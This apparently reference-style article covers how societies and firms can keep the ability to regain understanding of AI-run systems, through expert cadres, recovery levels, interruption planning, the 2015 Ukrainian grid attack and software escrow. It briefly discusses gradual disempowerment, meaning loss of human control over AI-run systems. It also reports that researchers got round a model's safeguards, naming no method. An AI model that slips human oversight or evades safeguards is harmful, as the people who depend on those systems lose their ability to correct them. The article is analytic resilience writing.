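# Knowledge reserves and standing expert cadres: keeping the ability to regain understanding of AI-run systems

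## What a reserve of understanding is meant to insure against

A knowledge reserve is a store of records, materials or trained people that a society or organisation keeps so it can regain understanding it has lost. Several papers published in 2026 propose such reserves for work that AI has taken over, in case people keep depending on AI-run systems after losing the ability to check them, repair them or do without them.

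Understanding a system here means being able to predict what it will do, check its work, repair it or replace it. People have this understanding if they can do these things when needed, and saying they could is not enough evidence. Trifonov and Levit (2026), in *The generative paradox*, a position paper on AI in education, ask what people can still "understand, challenge, repair, and adapt when assistance changes or disappears". They cite two studies of logical reasoning, with 698 participants, in which help from AI made answers more accurate but participants substantially overestimated their own performance. Staff who tell a manager that they could cope without the AI may therefore be sincere but wrong. Watching them work with the AI does not settle the question either, because people can produce good work with it that they could not have rebuilt alone.

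### How a loss becomes hard to reverse

Suppose a city water company lets an AI system run its pumps and chemical dosing. In the first year, the old operators still work there and could take over the same afternoon. Ten years later, most of them have retired, and the company has stopped hiring trainees because there is nothing for them to do. It has removed the manual control panels, and the AI now runs the network in a power-saving pattern that no operator ever ran by hand.

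The company could undo any one of these changes by calling back a few retirees, restarting the training course or buying new panels. But when all of them have happened, each gets in the way of undoing the others. Trainees need teachers, who have gone, and live work to practise on, which the AI now does. They would learn best by starting on a simpler network, but the company has dismantled it.

Irreversible incomprehension is a loss of understanding that people can no longer undo in the time and with the means they have. Suppose an AI runs a city's water supply, and the lead time, the time between starting to train people and their being able to help, is three years. The loss is a nuisance if the AI keeps working for those three years, but final for practical purposes if the AI fails when the city has two days of clean water in its tanks. An interruption is any period in which the AI that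 people normally rely on is unavailable or no longer trusted, including when it still runs but nobody dares to use its output.

Newcomers are a greater concern than experts who stop practising, because those experts at least had the skill once. People who learn a job alongside AI agents "may never develop the foundational skills" that experts need, according to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). The same paper treats solid knowledge of the field as a precondition for stepping in when automation fails.

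*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (Rohde, 2026) explains how a company could lose understanding of its systems without anyone acting in bad faith. AI produces visible, plausible output, and managers infer that it has replaced the underlying capability, which Rohde defines as the durable human ability to interpret, maintain, adapt and improve complex systems. Rohde calls this mistake masking. The managers then hire fewer people and rely more on outside platforms. Know-how leaves with the people who hold it, fewer newcomers learn through apprenticeship, and the weakness builds up unnoticed until it spreads beyond the firm. Rohde calls this later damage erosion. Part of the case rests on faults in AI-written code, which may be temporary. The erosion argument does not depend on those faults, because the better the AI is, the less reason a firm has to keep anyone in practice.

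Two other papers reach similar conclusions. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) sorts 8,356 risk scenarios involving AI agents at work and describes deskilling as "easy to miss until it is too late to reverse". *AI as Part of Self* (2026) describes a trap in which regaining independent judgement becomes too hard for people to manage, and blames unstructured delegation more than the loss of skill itself. These conclusions still rest on argument. Rohde offers a conceptual synthesis, and the scenarios describe what could go wrong, so neither can be used to estimate how many years a water company has before it can no longer regain lost understanding.

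### Deskilling and supersession

Deskilling is the loss of a skill because AI now does the work that kept it in practice. Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* gives earlier examples of technology displacing skilled workers, including archers after gunpowder and scribes and copyists after the printing press. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) distinguishes skills lost because a job disappears from skills lost because a machine takes over the skilled part of a job that survives. The second kind of loss is harder to notice because the staff list looks the same as before.

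Much of this loss does no harm. *Deskilling, AI and the questions we should be asking*, an article in the corporate training magazine Chief Learning Officer, argues that deskilling has contributed to many of the advances people now enjoy, and that the useful questions are how much of it to accept, where, and with what safeguards. That seems right. The article's exceptions are surgeons, who should still be able to operate if a robot fails halfway through a procedure, and airline pilots, who keep practising manual landings. In both cases, the machine can stop partway through a task that someone must then finish.

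Supersession, unlike deskilling, means AI doing work that no human expert has ever been able to do. The water company's retired operators, for example, never knew how to run the new pumping pattern, so calling them back would not restore it. A reserve can preserve skills that people once had, but against supersession it can offer only substitutes. One is the ability to check a result without being able to produce it, much as anyone can test whether a key opens a lock without knowing how to cut keys. Another is the ability to fall back on an older, simpler method, at lower quality and higher cost, if somebody has kept the equipment for it.

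The two processes also make each other worse. People who know how pumps and pipes behave under strain are best placed to judge whether a novel pumping pattern is safe, and deskilling leaves fewer of them.

### What people can write down, and what they cannot

Some knowledge is explicit, which means it can be put into words, figures or drawings. A bread recipe, for example, gives the weights of flour, water, salt and yeast, the rising time and the oven temperature. An experienced baker knows more than that. On a humid day the same recipe makes a stickier dough, and the baker corrects for it by feel. If asked for the rule, the baker will probably say that you stop when it feels right. An apprentice learns what "right" means by handling dough alongside someone who already knows.

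That second kind is tacit knowledge, which people have not written down and often cannot, and which they normally pass on by working together. Industrial systems involve a lot of it. Rohde adds institutional memory, the retained knowledge of how a system came to be the way it is. For example, a drawing shows that a valve stays shut, but the only person who knows why may be an engineer who was there when somebody opened it.

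AI can absorb some tacit knowledge that was never written down. Each time an expert corrects an AI's mistake or resolves an odd case, the correction becomes training data, and the next version of the system depends on the expert a little less. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) call this the Codifier's Curse in their theoretical paper *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. The know-how survives in a form that a machine can use but an apprentice cannot read. This makes it awkward to rely on as insurance against interruptions, because it becomes unavailable when the AI does.

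### Three instruments

Proposals and precedents for keeping understanding recoverable use three main instruments. Documentation escrow is a deposit of code, designs and instructions with a neutral holder, who releases it under agreed conditions. A recovery archive is a durable collection meant to help people rebuild technology after institutions fail. A standing expert cadre is a group of people paid to stay competent in work that AI normally does.

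| Instrument | What it stores | Whom it serves | How soon people can use it | What it cannot supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation escrow | Code, designs, build and operating instructions | A named beneficiary, typically a customer who depends on one supplier | After a release event, plus the time that competent staff need to get the material working | The competent staff |
| Recovery archive | Durable records, sometimes with samples or tools | People after a collapse, whom the makers of the archive may never meet | Slowly, since readers must first learn and then rebuild | Teachers, spare parts and a working industry |
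| Standing expert cadre | Practised people, with equipment to practise on | Whoever depends on the system now | At once for tasks that members have rehearsed, later for anything else | Work that no human has ever done, or AI's volume of output |

A release event is a condition, such as the supplier's bankruptcy, that entitles the beneficiary to receive an escrow deposit. Besides a contract, a cadre needs a stewardship programme, an institution that recruits, trains and tests its members, replaces them as they age, and keeps their records current.

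The instruments depend on one another. An escrow deposit is of little use to a customer with no engineers, and a cadre without drawings and source code has to work from memory. A cadre is the only one of the three that carries tacit knowledge directly, but it is also the one that costs money every year and disappears when the funding stops.

### The fear of permanent loss

These proposals also respond to a larger worry than equipment failure. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that incremental progress in AI, with no sudden takeover, could bring about an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems". It starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people. A state that depends on taxes from its citizens' work has a reason to educate them and listen to them, and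 human soldiers can refuse an order. Once AI does the work, these pressures weaken, and people have to rely more on votes and consumer choices, which have less leverage behind them.

Human understanding matters at two points in the argument made by Kulveit and colleagues. The first is what they call anticipatory disinvestment, in which firms and individuals who expect AI to take over a task stop spending on human skill in it before AI can do the task. The resulting shortage of skilled people becomes a further reason to automate. The second point comes much later, when financial markets move too fast for people to take part and AI-drafted laws become too complex for citizens to follow without AI help. By then the usual means of correcting a mistake may have failed too, which is why Kulveit and colleagues think recovery could become impossible.

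In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) suggests that governments might not step in because they attend to visible crises ahead of invisible structural risks. A pool of experts that shrinks by a few retirements a year is a structural risk that is very hard to see.

A reserve of experts would protect only one condition for recovery. Trifonov and Levit observe that detecting an error does not give a person permission to override the system, and that a person with formal authority may lack the competence to use it. A cadre could therefore understand an AI-run economy and have no power over it, though formal power would be of little use without that understanding. Kulveit and colleagues do not propose such a reserve. Their remedies involve measuring human influence, limiting AI influence, strengthening human control and researching how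 whole societies of people and AI systems could stay aligned with human interests. The closest they come is a requirement that AI systems or their outputs be highly understandable to people. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process they describe.

### Designs and calls for research

*Strategic Resilience Requires the Targeted Maintenance of Human Technical Capacities*, a position paper for the major machine learning conference ICML 2026, proposes a Strategic Human Capacity Reserve. The paper defines strategic resilience as a human society's ability to keep control of critical systems when advanced AI is competing for that control. It describes deskilling and supersession as trends that compound, and criticizes existing work on resilience for not treating the combination as a strategic problem.

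The paper presents the reserve as "one productive avenue for future research" and names three dimensions that need study: threat modelling, skill measurement and policy development. Threat modelling, a term from security work, means setting out what could go wrong and who or what could cause it. It sensibly comes first, since nobody can budget for a reserve before knowing what it is for. A reserve against a week-long outage would look very different from one against an AI that people have stopped trusting. Skill measurement has to establish which abilities people still have and how fast they are losing them. Policy development has to settle who runs the reserve and under what rules.

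Catalini and colleagues get to a similar idea, and a similar phrase, from economics. They argue that as AI makes it cheap to carry out work, the scarce resource becomes people's capacity to verify it. That capacity comes from experience, and they treat experience as a stock that drains unless practice refills it. In simplified notation, with S for the stock of experience, E for time in education, W for time in routine work and P for time in simulated practice, their equation reads:

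change in S = δ · E^γ · (W + σP)^(1−γ) − d · S

Here δ is how productive learning is, d is the rate at which experience fades, γ is the weight of theory relative to practice, and σ is the fidelity of the simulator. Both γ and σ lie between 0 and 1. Because education and practice are multiplied together, education alone adds nothing. If AI takes all the routine work, so that W is zero, and nobody pays for simulators, the first term is zero and the stock only shrinks. If γ is one half and every lost hour of work is replaced with an hour in a simulator of half fidelity, the inflow of new experience is about 71 percent of what it was.

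The paper's remedy, which follows from the equation, is for governments to fund "flight simulators for work". These would maintain a strategic human capital reserve of experts who stay sharp through simulated emergencies and could audit machines independently in a crisis. The paper notes that governments already subsidise training in aviation, medicine and defence, and proposes doing the same for cybersecurity, emergency response, infrastructure operations and macro-finance.

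This is a policy recommendation with a theory behind it, but it is far from a design. The proposal is one sentence long and doesn't specify a number of experts, a budget or an institution to run it. The equation is an assumption about how people learn, and its multiplicative form builds in the conclusion that theory without practice is worthless. The argument then depends entirely on σ, and the paper's confident claim that AI can generate excellent simulators is a forecast. The paper also calls preservation insufficient and recommends augmenting people with AI tools. That may be good advice for ordinary days, but it conflicts with the purpose of a reserve, because an expert who needs one machine's help to audit another may lose that help in the same outage.

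A more modest idea is to maintain experts' skills in their ordinary jobs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) suggests that a system for dividing work between people and AI agents should deliberately send people some tasks that the AI would otherwise get, accepting a small loss of efficiency. For junior staff, it should pick tasks at the edge of their ability and withdraw the AI's help as they improve. This practice would not itself be a reserve, but it could supply one with skilled people.

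The most detailed proposal, and also the narrowest, is Gan and Gan's *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which sets out how one organisation could keep enough skill to check work when its automated checker fails. It defines verification capacity as the task-specific capability that lets people detect a specified error without that checker. The organisation first names an error it must be able to catch, then works out what evidence would remain if the checker were unavailable. Finally, it assesses whether its present experts, plus the training it has already committed to, can keep catching the error until help arrives.

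The last step is why Gan and Gan say a promise to retrain is not a reserve. Training that starts when the checker fails cannot help with decisions made before it takes effect. Until then, the organisation depends on the skill it already has and on that skill's survival rate, the share of a capability that remains after one period without new practice or training. In one of their examples, with a four-period delay and a loss of a tenth per period, the organisation must start with about 37 percent more capability than it needs. They also distinguish a capability floor from the usual aim of keeping average costs low, which an organisation can meet and still have nobody ready when the checker fails. The floor is a minimum level of unaided human performance that must hold at all times, whatever the expected cost.

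Some regulators already impose a practice floor, a minimum amount of recent hands-on work for each expert. Gan and Gan cite an American rule that bars airline pilots from serving unless they have made three takeoffs and landings in the aircraft type within the preceding 90 days. The European Union's AI Act requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to assign oversight to competent people but, as Gan and Gan point out, does not specify how those people stay competent once AI does the routine work.

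Gan and Gan's framework uses quantities that an organisation can estimate from detection tests and training records, but it is still only a design on paper. Gan and Gan say that existing evidence does not establish whether a change in practice itself alters later unaided detection, and they propose a long-running study to find out. The framework also covers only error detection, which is one part of understanding as defined above. A reviewer who spots a fault may not know how to repair it. The framework also handles only one specified error and one recognised failure at a time. A power grid or a payment system would need a great many such calculations, and somebody would have to decide which to do first.

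## Deciding what must stay recoverable, and how quickly

An organisation that uses AI in hundreds of places cannot keep people ready to take over all of them. It can choose more sensibly which to cover if it starts from the services people receive, such as electricity or card payments, and works back to the AI behind them. British financial regulators already require something similar. A firm must identify its important business services and set an impact tolerance for each, which is the most disruption to that service it can accept. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) extends the method to AI. The firm lists every AI component that a service relies on, including any that came inside a purchased product and were never entered in the firm's register. It then assesses how badly the service would suffer without each component and how easily that component could be replaced.

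*When Not to Automate* (2026) ranks jobs in a similar way. Its score for lost resilience rises if a role has no manual fallback, involves work that cannot wait long, rarely catches novel threats, or has many automated systems depending on it. A loan-approval role with no manual fallback, 24 hours of tolerable downtime and three dependent systems scores about 0.61. A lender can use such scores to rank a long list of roles, but not to decide how many people to keep or what they should be able to do, because that depends on the interruption they have to cover.

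### Kinds of interruption

| Interruption | Warning | Typical length | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short outage | None, or minutes | Minutes to days | Everything except the AI, which comes back unchanged |
| A supplier or government cuts off access | Hours to months | Weeks, or for good | The equipment, other suppliers' AI and sometimes the same supplier's other models |
| A discovered fault destroys trust in the AI | None, though the fault may be old | Until someone finds out what went wrong | The AI still runs, but nobody can rely on its output or its records |
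| Deliberate shutdown | As much as the decision-makers allow | Months, or for good | Everything else, unless the order covers all AI |
| General collapse | None, or years of decline | Years or longer | Perhaps very little, since power, communications and employers may all fail |

Of these, a loss of trust is the hardest to assign a start date. Shelby describes silent degradation, in which a model keeps answering on time and in the expected format while its answers get worse. The customers may have changed, or the supplier may have altered the model. In Shelby's example, a credit model starts scoring a new type of customer, and the firm records no breach because the service never went down. A firm therefore needs a tolerance for wrong answers as well as for downtime, with a threshold at which it will treat the model as failed. Shelby concedes that this is much harder when the firm reaches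 the model through a supplier's interface and cannot see inside it. Whoever takes over will also have to review decisions made before anybody noticed the problem.

If an attacker is involved, they may be using the system to cause damage. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, advises companies to assume in their plans that their control system is working against safe operation.

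A deliberate shutdown ought to be the easiest case, since its planners can pick a date that leaves time for training, though they may not think to do so. *AI Debris* (2026) observes that organisations often expect the old abilities to return by themselves once they remove an AI system, but this may not happen. An emergency shutdown leaves no time for training. It affects operators in the same way as a cut-off, except that it may remove every supplier's AI at once, including the one they were keeping as a backup.

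### Four levels of recovery

Suppose an AI runs a regional power grid. It decides how much power each station and battery supplies, opens and closes the circuit breakers that connect lines, and schedules repairs. People could recover four abilities.

**Running the grid by hand** means that crews keep electricity flowing without the AI, less efficiently and perhaps with planned power cuts. Crews need manual controls, a way to talk to each other, written procedures and practice, but they don't need to know why the AI set the grid up as it did. Manual operation usually has to be working within hours.

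**Detecting errors** means that engineers can tell when one of the AI's decisions is wrong, for example when a switching plan would leave a hospital dependent on one ageing line. To do this, they need measurements that do not come through the AI. This ability matters most while the AI is still running and, if lost, must be restored before the next dangerous decision.

**Repairing the system** means finding the cause of a fault and removing it, by replacing a controller, reloading clean software or correcting a setting. Engineers need spare parts, drawings and source material, which the owner may hold or may have to obtain from escrow. The company that built the AI model may be the only one that can repair the model itself. Repairs take days to months.

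**Redesigning or replacing it.** Engineers build a different way of controlling the grid, which may be much simpler. This takes design skill, manufacturers, money and probably years.

These abilities belong to different people. A line crew that can restore power by hand may not notice a faulty generation schedule, and the analyst who spots the fault may never have closed a breaker. Planners therefore need to set a separate deadline for each ability and compare it with the time it would take to train anyone the reserve lacks.

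Some of the grid's work is too fast for people, however well trained they are. For this reason, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, assign millisecond load balancing to full automation. They want a person to approve each step in restoring service, and people in command during a crisis. The fallback for the millisecond work has to be a simpler automatic device, such as a relay that disconnects a line when the current gets too high. The cadre needs to know how to set and test that device.

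### Restoring something simpler

Restoring power and understanding the AI-run grid are different goals. If the AI coordinates thousands of batteries in a superhuman way, explaining how would be a research project that might never finish, and part of it would have to be redone whenever the supplier updated the model. To restore power, engineers can write down, teach and rehearse a fixed schedule for a few large power stations, with wide safety margins and manual switching. This usually costs less to prepare for because the schedule stays the same from year to year.

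E&E News, an American energy news service, describes a proposal of this kind by three grid security specialists, Michael Assante, Tim Roxey and Andy Bochman, to put more people and non-programmable backup controls on the most vital parts of the American grid. One of them remembered a man called Fred, who used to sleep at the substation and change a setting when told to. Cris Thomas, a security strategist, said that pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence would be a step backward, and preferred better patching and more secure code. His objection is fair if attackers are the only worry, but patching doesn't help a grid whose supplier has withdrawn the AI, or whose AI makes bad decisions without being attacked.

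The simpler system can still be expensive. If the AI has let the owner run the lines closer to their limits and close some power stations, manual operation will not meet the whole demand. The owner must then keep spare capacity or decide in advance which customers will lose power. Restoring a simpler system also doesn't answer questions such as whether the AI had been damaging transformers or whether the AI is safe to switch back on. Answering them requires people who can detect errors in the AI-run grid, even if they couldn't rebuild it.

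The same choice applies to recovery from a collapse of civilisation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that such a recovery "need not reproduce today's institutions or technologies". They judge it by whether people keep or can restore enough capacity for a viable future. A reserve meant for that case can leave out most of what an AI-run grid does, provided its users can generate some electricity.

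### When no human reserve is needed

Shelby sorts AI dependencies by what the firm could do if it lost them. A dependency is substitutable if another model or supplier could take over with acceptable effort. It is degradable if the service could switch in time to a reduced or non-AI method. It is irreducible if nothing could take over. Trained people are only one fallback, and often not the cheapest.

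A second AI is an adequate backup if it is independent of whatever has failed. This independence is harder to arrange than it looks, because two products from different vendors may run on the same underlying model. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank uses a single supplier's model for its customer-service assistant, its internal tools and its document checks for new customers, so all of them would fail together, although none may be critical alone. *When Not to Automate* also argues that AI systems fail in correlated ways in novel or hostile conditions, which is when a backup is most likely to be needed. If two systems disagree about whether a switching plan is safe, somebody has to work out which one is right.

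Users already know how an older model behaves, and if they keep a copy on their own computers, no supplier can withdraw it. Ordinary software with fixed rules can also be enough. Shelby describes a firm that replaces its rule-based payment monitoring with a machine-learning model. If the firm scraps the old rules, it creates an irreducible dependency in a critical service, which it could have avoided by keeping the rules and maintaining them.

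The remaining option is to stop work until the AI is running again. A company that uses AI to draft its advertisements can wait a month. A lender that can wait a day for loan decisions needs no reserve for an hour-long outage, but it may need one for a week-long outage. A power grid cannot stop, because hospitals and water pumps depend on it.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive cybersecurity. The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards and had used it to identify software vulnerabilities.

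Anthropic received an export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred all foreign nationals from the Fable and Mythos models, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Kahn (2026) had reported the shutdown by shortly after midnight in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*.

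The government let a set of American organisations resume using Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic began restoring access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. According to the news report *Fable's Return and Fallout*, no earlier government intervention had led to the suspension of general access to a model.

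Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available throughout, and the order did not affect its competitors. Customers could send their work to another model, so the event tested substitution but did not show whether people could have taken over. It was also an easy test, because Fable 5 had been public for three days and few customers can have come to depend on it or dismantled what they used before. If the same order had come a year later, many more customers would have done so.

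If Anthropic is right that Mythos 5 was better than any other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, its users had a harder time because any substitute was weaker. Those outside the group approved on 26 June also waited longer to get it back.

Fable 5 also came back changed. Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but the filter also stopped harmless coding requests more often and passed them to Opus 4.8. Customers who had tested Fable 5 before the suspension could not assume that their results still held.

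Kahn reports that in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using all Anthropic models after the company refused the Pentagon's contract terms. An agency that had kept an older Claude model in reserve would have lost that too, and would have needed a model from a different supplier.

### The Ukrainian grid in December 2015

Operators of an AI-run grid would have to prepare for losing the use of their control system and then being unable to trust it, as happened to operators in Ukraine, although no AI was involved there. At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, intruders began opening circuit breakers at three regional electricity companies. The attacks started within 30 minutes of each other and cut off about 225,000 customers. The companies ran their substations through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the computer systems dispatchers use to monitor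 a grid and operate its switches remotely. The intruders had stolen passwords beforehand. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) describes how operators watched cursors move across their screens and could not log back in.

The intruders also tried to prevent a recovery by wiping computers, interfering with backup power supplies and flooding a call centre with thousands of calls. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by security specialists at SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre (E-ISAC), describes the most damaging step, in which the intruders overwrote the built-in software of the devices that carried commands to the substations. Even if the operators had recovered their workstations, they could not have closed the breakers remotely.

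So crews drove to the substations, switched them to manual and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back everywhere in three to six hours, according to SANS, the security training organisation that worked on the analysis.

This worked partly because the substations still had their Soviet-era manual controls, E&E News reports, and because the crews knew where to go. The job was simple because the intruders had opened breakers without wrecking the lines behind them. SANS adds that a distribution grid keeps delivering power without SCADA unless something changes the state of its switches, so the crews did not have to adjust it from minute to minute. The areas were also small. Marty Edwards, who then ran the US government's team for industrial control emergencies, told E&E News that manual control is easier in one small region than across several states.

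Luck also helped. Sobczak and Behr note that the day was unusually mild for December, hospitals kept generators and customers were used to power cuts.

The worst-hit companies restored power long before they could rely on their networks again, so they stayed in manual mode for months. Assante, who worked on the SANS analysis, asked how a utility in that position would know that no other malicious software was still hidden in its equipment. In terms of the four levels, the companies could run the grid by hand the same evening but needed months before they could vouch for the system that normally ran it. A reserve with only enough people for one night would have been exhausted long before then.

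SANS warned that utilities more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large parts of their systems this way. FERC, the US energy regulator, and NERC, the body responsible for grid reliability, concluded in 2017 that all the US utilities they studied could still carry out their restoration plans without SCADA or energy management systems. Some had planned for losing these systems, while others were relying on general emergency preparation. FERC and NERC were judging plans, at companies where people still made the decisions in normal times, so their conclusion is weaker evidence for a grid where an AI has made those decisions for ten years.

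### What the reserve should meet

Shelby argues that a documented fallback with no resources is not a control. Human oversight counts only if the manual route has staff who can work without the AI and who practise doing so often enough. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" where a firm has let the old process deteriorate. In one example, a firm keeps a contact centre as the backup for its AI assistant, then is tempted to cut the centre's staff because the assistant works so well.

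The specification below therefore ends with a test. It also draws on advice from two sources. FERC (2016) advises utilities to test any change to a restoration plan. E-ISAC and SANS recommend spare devices, protected copies of known good software and the ability to run parts of a grid as separate islands. The grid figures are invented.

| Item | What the owner decides | Example for a regional grid |
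|---|---|---|
| Minimum service | Who must have what, even on the worst day | Hospitals and water pumps always, homes eight hours a day |
| Interruption | Its kind, warning and length, and what still works | All AI lost without warning for 90 days; radios and fuel available; control network not trusted |
| Point of failure | How wrong the AI must be before the owner stops using it | Any switching order that engineers cannot explain within an hour |
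| Deadlines | A time for each level of recovery | Run by hand in 4 hours, check the AI's settings in 3 days, repair controls in 30 days, replace the system in 2 years |
| Target | The AI-run system or a simpler one | Fixed generation schedule, manual switching, separate islands if necessary |
| Alternatives | Which substitutes would survive this interruption | A second supplier's AI covers a cut-off, but not a shutdown of all AI |
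| People | The capability floor, and relief for the whole period | Two trained crews in each district at all times, with replacements for 90 days |
| Equipment and records | What people need in their hands | Manual controls, radios, spare devices, current drawings, clean software kept offline |
| Authority | Who may disconnect the AI, and who may reconnect it | The duty engineer disconnects; an independent team approves the return |
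| Proof | A test that the reserve can fail | Every year one district runs for a day without AI, and again after any major change |

If the exercise fails, or the owner cannot fill in the deadlines, the dependency is irreducible for now. In that case, Shelby advises planning an exit and making the AI easier to replace, for instance by connecting it through an interface that would also accept another supplier's model. For a grid, the owner may also have to restore the manual controls.

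## Placing documentation and source material in escrow

Engineers who have to repair or replace the software that runs a grid need material that its supplier normally keeps secret. Suppliers deliver software as object code, which a computer can run but people cannot practically read, and keep the source code, which programmers write and change. Raymond, in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers*, compares object code to a restaurant meal and source code to its recipe. If the chef dies, a customer with the recipe can take it to another chef. In documentation escrow, a neutral party holds the source code until the supplier can no longer maintain the software.

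Escrow is common in software agreements. In Iron Mountain's *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009), 62 percent of the 174 technology and business leaders surveyed said their companies always or sometimes include it. Iron Mountain, a records storage company, sold escrow services at the time.

### From deposit to release

In a software escrow agreement, the supplier sends the working software to the customer and the material behind it to an escrow agent. *A Framework for Automated Verification in Software Escrow* (Weigl, Binder and colleagues) lists what the agent should receive: source code, libraries (ready-made code the program relies on), licences, documentation, design models, test cases, databases and the build environment. The build environment includes the compiler, which turns source code into object code, and the settings the developer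 used with it.

Every new version makes the deposit out of date. The American law firm Morgan Lewis (2014) advises customers to require updates on a fixed schedule or within a set time after each release.

The parties argue most about release events, according to Morgan Lewis. Typical ones are the supplier's insolvency and its failure to maintain the software. Iron Mountain staff interviewed in the company's *IDG research* have also seen agreements that release the code if a founder or lead technologist dies or leaves. The owner of an AI-run grid would want to add withdrawal of the model as a release event. That would help if the supplier chose to withdraw the model, but probably not if a government ordered the withdrawal, as in June 2026, because the escrow agent might have to obey the same order.

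To obtain a release, the customer sends the agent notice that a release event has occurred. Under the more common arrangement Raymond describes, the supplier then has a set period to object, and if it does, the agent keeps the material until the dispute ends. Under the alternative, release on demand, the agent hands over the material at once, and a supplier who disagrees must go to court afterwards. Agents do not usually decide who is right. Iron Mountain, for example, waits for joint instructions from both sides or an order from a judge or arbitrator. If the supplier has moved and never receives the notice, the customer gets the code by default.

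A grid company that has set a 30-day deadline for repairing its controls cannot wait for an arbitrator to release the escrowed material, so it needs release on demand or its own sealed copy on site.

The customer also needs permission to use the escrowed material, because the supplier still holds the copyright in the source code. SCL's *Escrow Agreements* (2004), written by a British technology lawyer, recommends a licence that covers everything the customer expects to do, including bringing in contractors. These rights typically last as long as the customer's original licence, according to Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner Source Code Escrow Part 2* (2014). Escode's *Please release my software escrow*, from a seller of escrow services, warns that the customer may use the material only to keep the software running, and that the escrow agreement ends on release. A customer who then finds a gap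 in the material cannot ask for another deposit. An owner who plans to build a replacement should negotiate at the start for the right to study the code for that purpose.

Escrow has worked. Trans World ran kiosks on software from a small startup, Fullplay Media Systems, and insisted on a source code deposit. When Fullplay filed for bankruptcy after the kiosks went live, Trans World obtained the code and kept them running, according to CNN Money's *Keeping your source code safe* (2006). Iron Mountain describes a publishing company that obtained a failed supplier's source code and also hired some of its engineers. The engineers brought tacit knowledge that no deposit contains, so this case is weaker evidence for what a deposit can do alone.

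### Grades of verification

An agent may promise very little about what it is storing. A contract used by the escrow agent SourceFile frees it from any duty to determine whether the parcel is complete, or whether it contains the source material at all. Testing is normally an extra service. A 1999 guide from the European standards body CEN, which Weigl and colleagues summarise, distinguishes standard, full and custom verification. Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ* divides the work more finely. Together they give roughly this ladder:

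| Grade | What the tester does | What it catches | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receipt | Compares the parcel with the supplier's list | A missing disc or a wrong label | Anything about the contents |
| Inventory | Opens the files, scans for viruses and looks for build instructions | Unreadable files, absent documents | Code that will not build |
| Rebuild | Compiles the program away from the developer's office | Missing libraries, tools and steps | A deposit of the wrong version |
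| Comparison | Checks the rebuilt program against the one the customer runs | An old or altered deposit | Faults that appear only in use |
| Full use | Installs the rebuilt program and runs tests on it | Missing data, settings or connections | Code that works but that a newcomer cannot follow |
| Maintainability review | Measures how tangled the code is and reads the documentation | Unexplained or needlessly complex parts | Knowledge that nobody wrote down |

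For a reserve, the rebuild is the lowest grade worth relying on, since it is the first that requires someone outside the supplier to use the deposit. The owner learns more if the engineers who would take over in an interruption do the testing, because a specialist at the agent may guess a missing compiler setting from experience when the owner's staff may not.

### What goes missing

Iron Mountain reports that developers often accidentally leave build instructions and third-party tools out of their deposits. According to its FAQ, more than 76 percent of the deposits sent for analysis were incomplete, 38 percent had no build or configuration instructions, and 92 percent needed further input from the developer to compile. The last figure is the most worrying, because the customer will not have the developer's help after a release.

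However, these numbers come from a company that sells verification, and they vary. Iron Mountain put the share of incomplete deposits at 66 percent in 2009, while its entry in a vendor directory gives 80 to 90 percent. The company does not explain what counts as incomplete, and it verifies only about half of its deposits, which may not be typical of the rest.

Even a careful supplier may be unable to deposit all of a product's source code. EscrowTech's *The Purpose of Software Escrow (And How to Do It Right)*, also from an escrow seller, gives the example of a word processor whose spell checker comes from another company. The supplier may not have the checker's source code, or may have no right to deposit it.

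There is much less independent evidence. Weigl and colleagues built a tool that screens deposits and tested it on aTunes, an open-source music player with 81,915 lines of code, treating its public code repository as the deposit and its official release as the customer's copy. The program compiled, and once they used the right compiler version, the rebuilt files matched the release, except for some files for platforms they had not built. They found no description of the overall architecture. External programs that aTunes needs on Linux were absent, and nine libraries had missing or unreadable licence information. The tool also flagged 71 files that appeared to call web services, such as the music site Last.fm. These services cannot be deposited because they run on someone else's computers, but they supplied only optional features in aTunes.

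One program cannot show how common such gaps are. It was also an easy case, since open-source developers, unlike commercial suppliers, expect strangers to build their code. Even so, the kinds of gap match what the sellers describe.

### When the supplier goes bankrupt

Customers often want escrow in case a supplier fails, but American bankruptcy law makes release of the escrowed material least certain in that case. A court-supervised trustee, or the bankrupt company acting in that role, decides which unfinished contracts to keep and which to reject.

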